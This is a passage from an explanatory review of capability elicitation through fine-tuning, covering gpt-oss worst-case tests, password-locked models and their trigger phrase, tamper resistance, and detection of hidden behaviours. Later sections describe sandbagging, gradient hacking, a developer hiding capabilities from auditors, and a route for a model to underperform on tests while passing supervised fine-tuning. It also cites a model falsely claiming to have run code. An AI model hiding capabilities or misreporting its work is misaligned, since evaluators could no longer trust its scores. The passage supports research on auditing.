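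The training barely helped in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to browsing, but the original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped with only 4% of them. They also tried SFT on successful solutions and several ways of sampling more attempts, none of which added more than four points. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, which the model's earlier training was already meant to fix.

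OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The finding helped OpenAI decide to release the weights.

It is hard to say how far the estimate falls short of the true worst case. The training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the tools around the model were simple. Wallace and colleagues also did not try further pre-training on the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that this might have added more than RL did. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model without that cut. The comparison with other open-weight models is cautious, because those models received no such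 fine-tuning and their scores are probably too low.

### Recovering capabilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the full capabilities of gpt-oss, so its test can't show how much fine-tuning missed. To measure this, researchers hide a capability in a model themselves and check how much of it fine-tuning recovers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the start and end of the prompt. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. The last column compares the result with the locked model's score when it receives the password.

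| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates | Recovery with high-quality example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Nearly complete |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Nearly complete |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A large gap remained |
| MMLU questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Nearly complete |

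On the tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. The gap in explaining errors closed when the examples came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, so the earlier examples seem to have caused it. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

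The quality of the examples limited how much performance fine-tuning recovered. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they could with the password, however many examples they saw. An evaluator whose best examples come from a weaker model could therefore badly underestimate a stronger one. RL, which needs a way to check answers but no examples, recovered most of the performance on both code tasks. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model, while imitating Pythia-1B, produced too few correct answers to reinforce.

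These locks were fairly easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the hidden skill to a high level just before locking it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. They note that a developer who wanted to deceive auditors could use self-destructing models, the technique behind MLAC, to resist fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking on prompts without the password to make password-locked models' hidden capabilities harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both the ordinary and the hardened models, but steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the hardened models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

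The result fits what Che and colleagues found when they used circuit breaking as a defence. The best prompt attack raised the biosecurity score only from 26% to 28%, while the best attack on the activations or weights raised it to 66%. However, circuit breaking does not simulate fine-tuning, so neither experiment shows how evaluators would fare against a model trained to resist fine-tuning.

### Telling recovery from teaching

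A high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model had the capability beforehand. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one, and notes that the score before fine-tuning can be the same in both cases. Eliciting a latent capability may take far less data and compute. Someone checking whether a model conceals an ability has to determine which of the two happened, while for someone estimating what attackers could do with open weights, the distinction matters mainly because it affects how much data and compute they would need.

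One way to tell them apart is to make learning difficult. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, updated only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights and compared the result with training all of them:

$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction }p}{\text{score after training all the weights}}.$$

Eliciting a behaviour already present in the model should require fine-tuning fewer weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, though ordinary prompts rarely reveal this. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights gave an $R$ of 0.64 for this behaviour. It gave 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive prompt search had found in the model. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the model learned all three behaviours, so the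 difference disappeared.

The method tests tendencies rather than capabilities, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. But it suggests that an evaluator should run two tests, one with strong fine-tuning, which gives a better estimate of the worst case, and one with deliberately weak fine-tuning, which gives better evidence of what was already in the model.

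### Could a model resist fine-tuning on its own?

In all of these experiments, people hid the capability. Some researchers also worry that a model could learn to underperform in evaluations, which is called sandbagging, and keep doing so during fine-tuning. An early forum post, *Gradient hacking*, describes how a model with a goal of its own might influence its training, for example by becoming brittle if training changes the goal. The research group EleutherAI tried to build an example by hand. According to its *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, the group's discussion produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

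A later post, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, uses tamper resistance as indirect evidence about whether a model could make itself resist SFT. It considers a model of roughly human ability that has acquired a goal in training and would benefit from deployment. Evaluators will withhold deployment if SFT reveals dangerous capabilities, so the model has to steer its training towards weights that still score badly after SFT. TAR searches for such weights directly, and its developers control the data, the loss and the optimiser, whereas the model can act only through its activations and outputs, which the developers could also change. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can still undo TAR, so the post concludes that current models would find it hard to produce lasting resistance themselves.

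The evidence about TAR is sound, but it covers only one method of searching for weights that resist fine-tuning. TAR simulated 64 fine-tuning steps at a time and used approximate gradients, so it could easily have missed such weights even if they exist. The post allows for this possibility, and for better methods in future.

The comparison of control also leaves out time, because TAR is applied for a short period after pre-training, while a model could in principle influence its weights for much longer. In a toy task with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models if they had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi found a larger effect when they suppressed medical text throughout pre-training. Neither effect was permanent, but both suggest that failures after pre-training are weaker evidence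 of what is possible during it.

A more serious problem is that a sandbagging model needs to survive only the fine-tuning that its evaluators run, whereas TAR counts as a failure because some attacks defeat it. TAR's biosecurity model stayed near chance after most of its developers' own attacks, so an evaluator who ran only one of those would have found almost nothing. The argument therefore holds only if evaluators vary their methods as widely as attackers do. The sandbagging model's task is harder than TAR's in another respect, because it has to stay useful enough to deploy, and the damage that TAR causes would show up in any test of written answers.

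Redwood Research describes a way for a model to underperform on a test without resisting training. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the next word of answers that someone else wrote, whereas during the test it continues its own text. If it can tell these two situations apart, it could imitate the examples well in training and still underperform when it writes its own answers. Evaluators could splice human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points, or watch for a growing gap between how well it predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

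Commenters on the forum post disagreed mostly about other kinds of training. One argued that SFT should be reversible, since suitable counterevidence can undo anything a model has learned. Another replied that common optimisers behave more like a cooling material, which can settle into a state that is hard to leave. Several were more worried about RL, where the model's own attempts become its training data. RL can't reinforce a good strategy that the model never tries, and this happened with the locked models in mathematics, though not by intent. One commenter also suggested that RL could leave a backdoor that later training can't remove without the trigger. The password experiments are some evidence against this in the case of capabilities, because evaluators want to change the model's behaviour without the trigger and can train that behaviour directly.

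### Reading a failed elicitation

Deliberate tamper resistance already makes models appear less capable than they are, which is what evaluators worry about. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best attack on the activations or weights raised a TAR model's biosecurity score only from 28% to 36%, while the original Llama-3 scored 70%. An evaluator with the same budget might conclude that the TAR model knew little biology. But longer attacks in Qi and colleagues' re-tests recovered most of the lost score.

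A failed elicitation means little unless the evaluators report how many training steps and distinct examples they used, which learning rates and optimisers they tried, how good the example answers were, and how many runs they did. Finding no dangerous capability after 16 steps is weaker evidence that the model lacks one than finding none after a search costing a million dollars. Even a long test needs to include different kinds of attack, because TAR's resistance varied between them.

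The evaluator should also check that the fine-tuning worked. If the model's loss on its own training examples stays high, as it did in one of TAR's original tests, the model hasn't learned even those answers, and a low test score is almost no evidence of what it knows. Poor writing is another warning sign. Che and colleagues' TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

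If developers test their own model only after adding tamper resistance, a low score could mean that the defence has made the model safer, or only that it has made the test weaker. They can avoid much of this confusion by also measuring the model's dangerous capabilities before they add the defence. The undefended model's score after thorough fine-tuning is the better estimate of what an attacker gains if the defence fails. A separate test of the defended model can then measure how much work the defence adds for an attacker.
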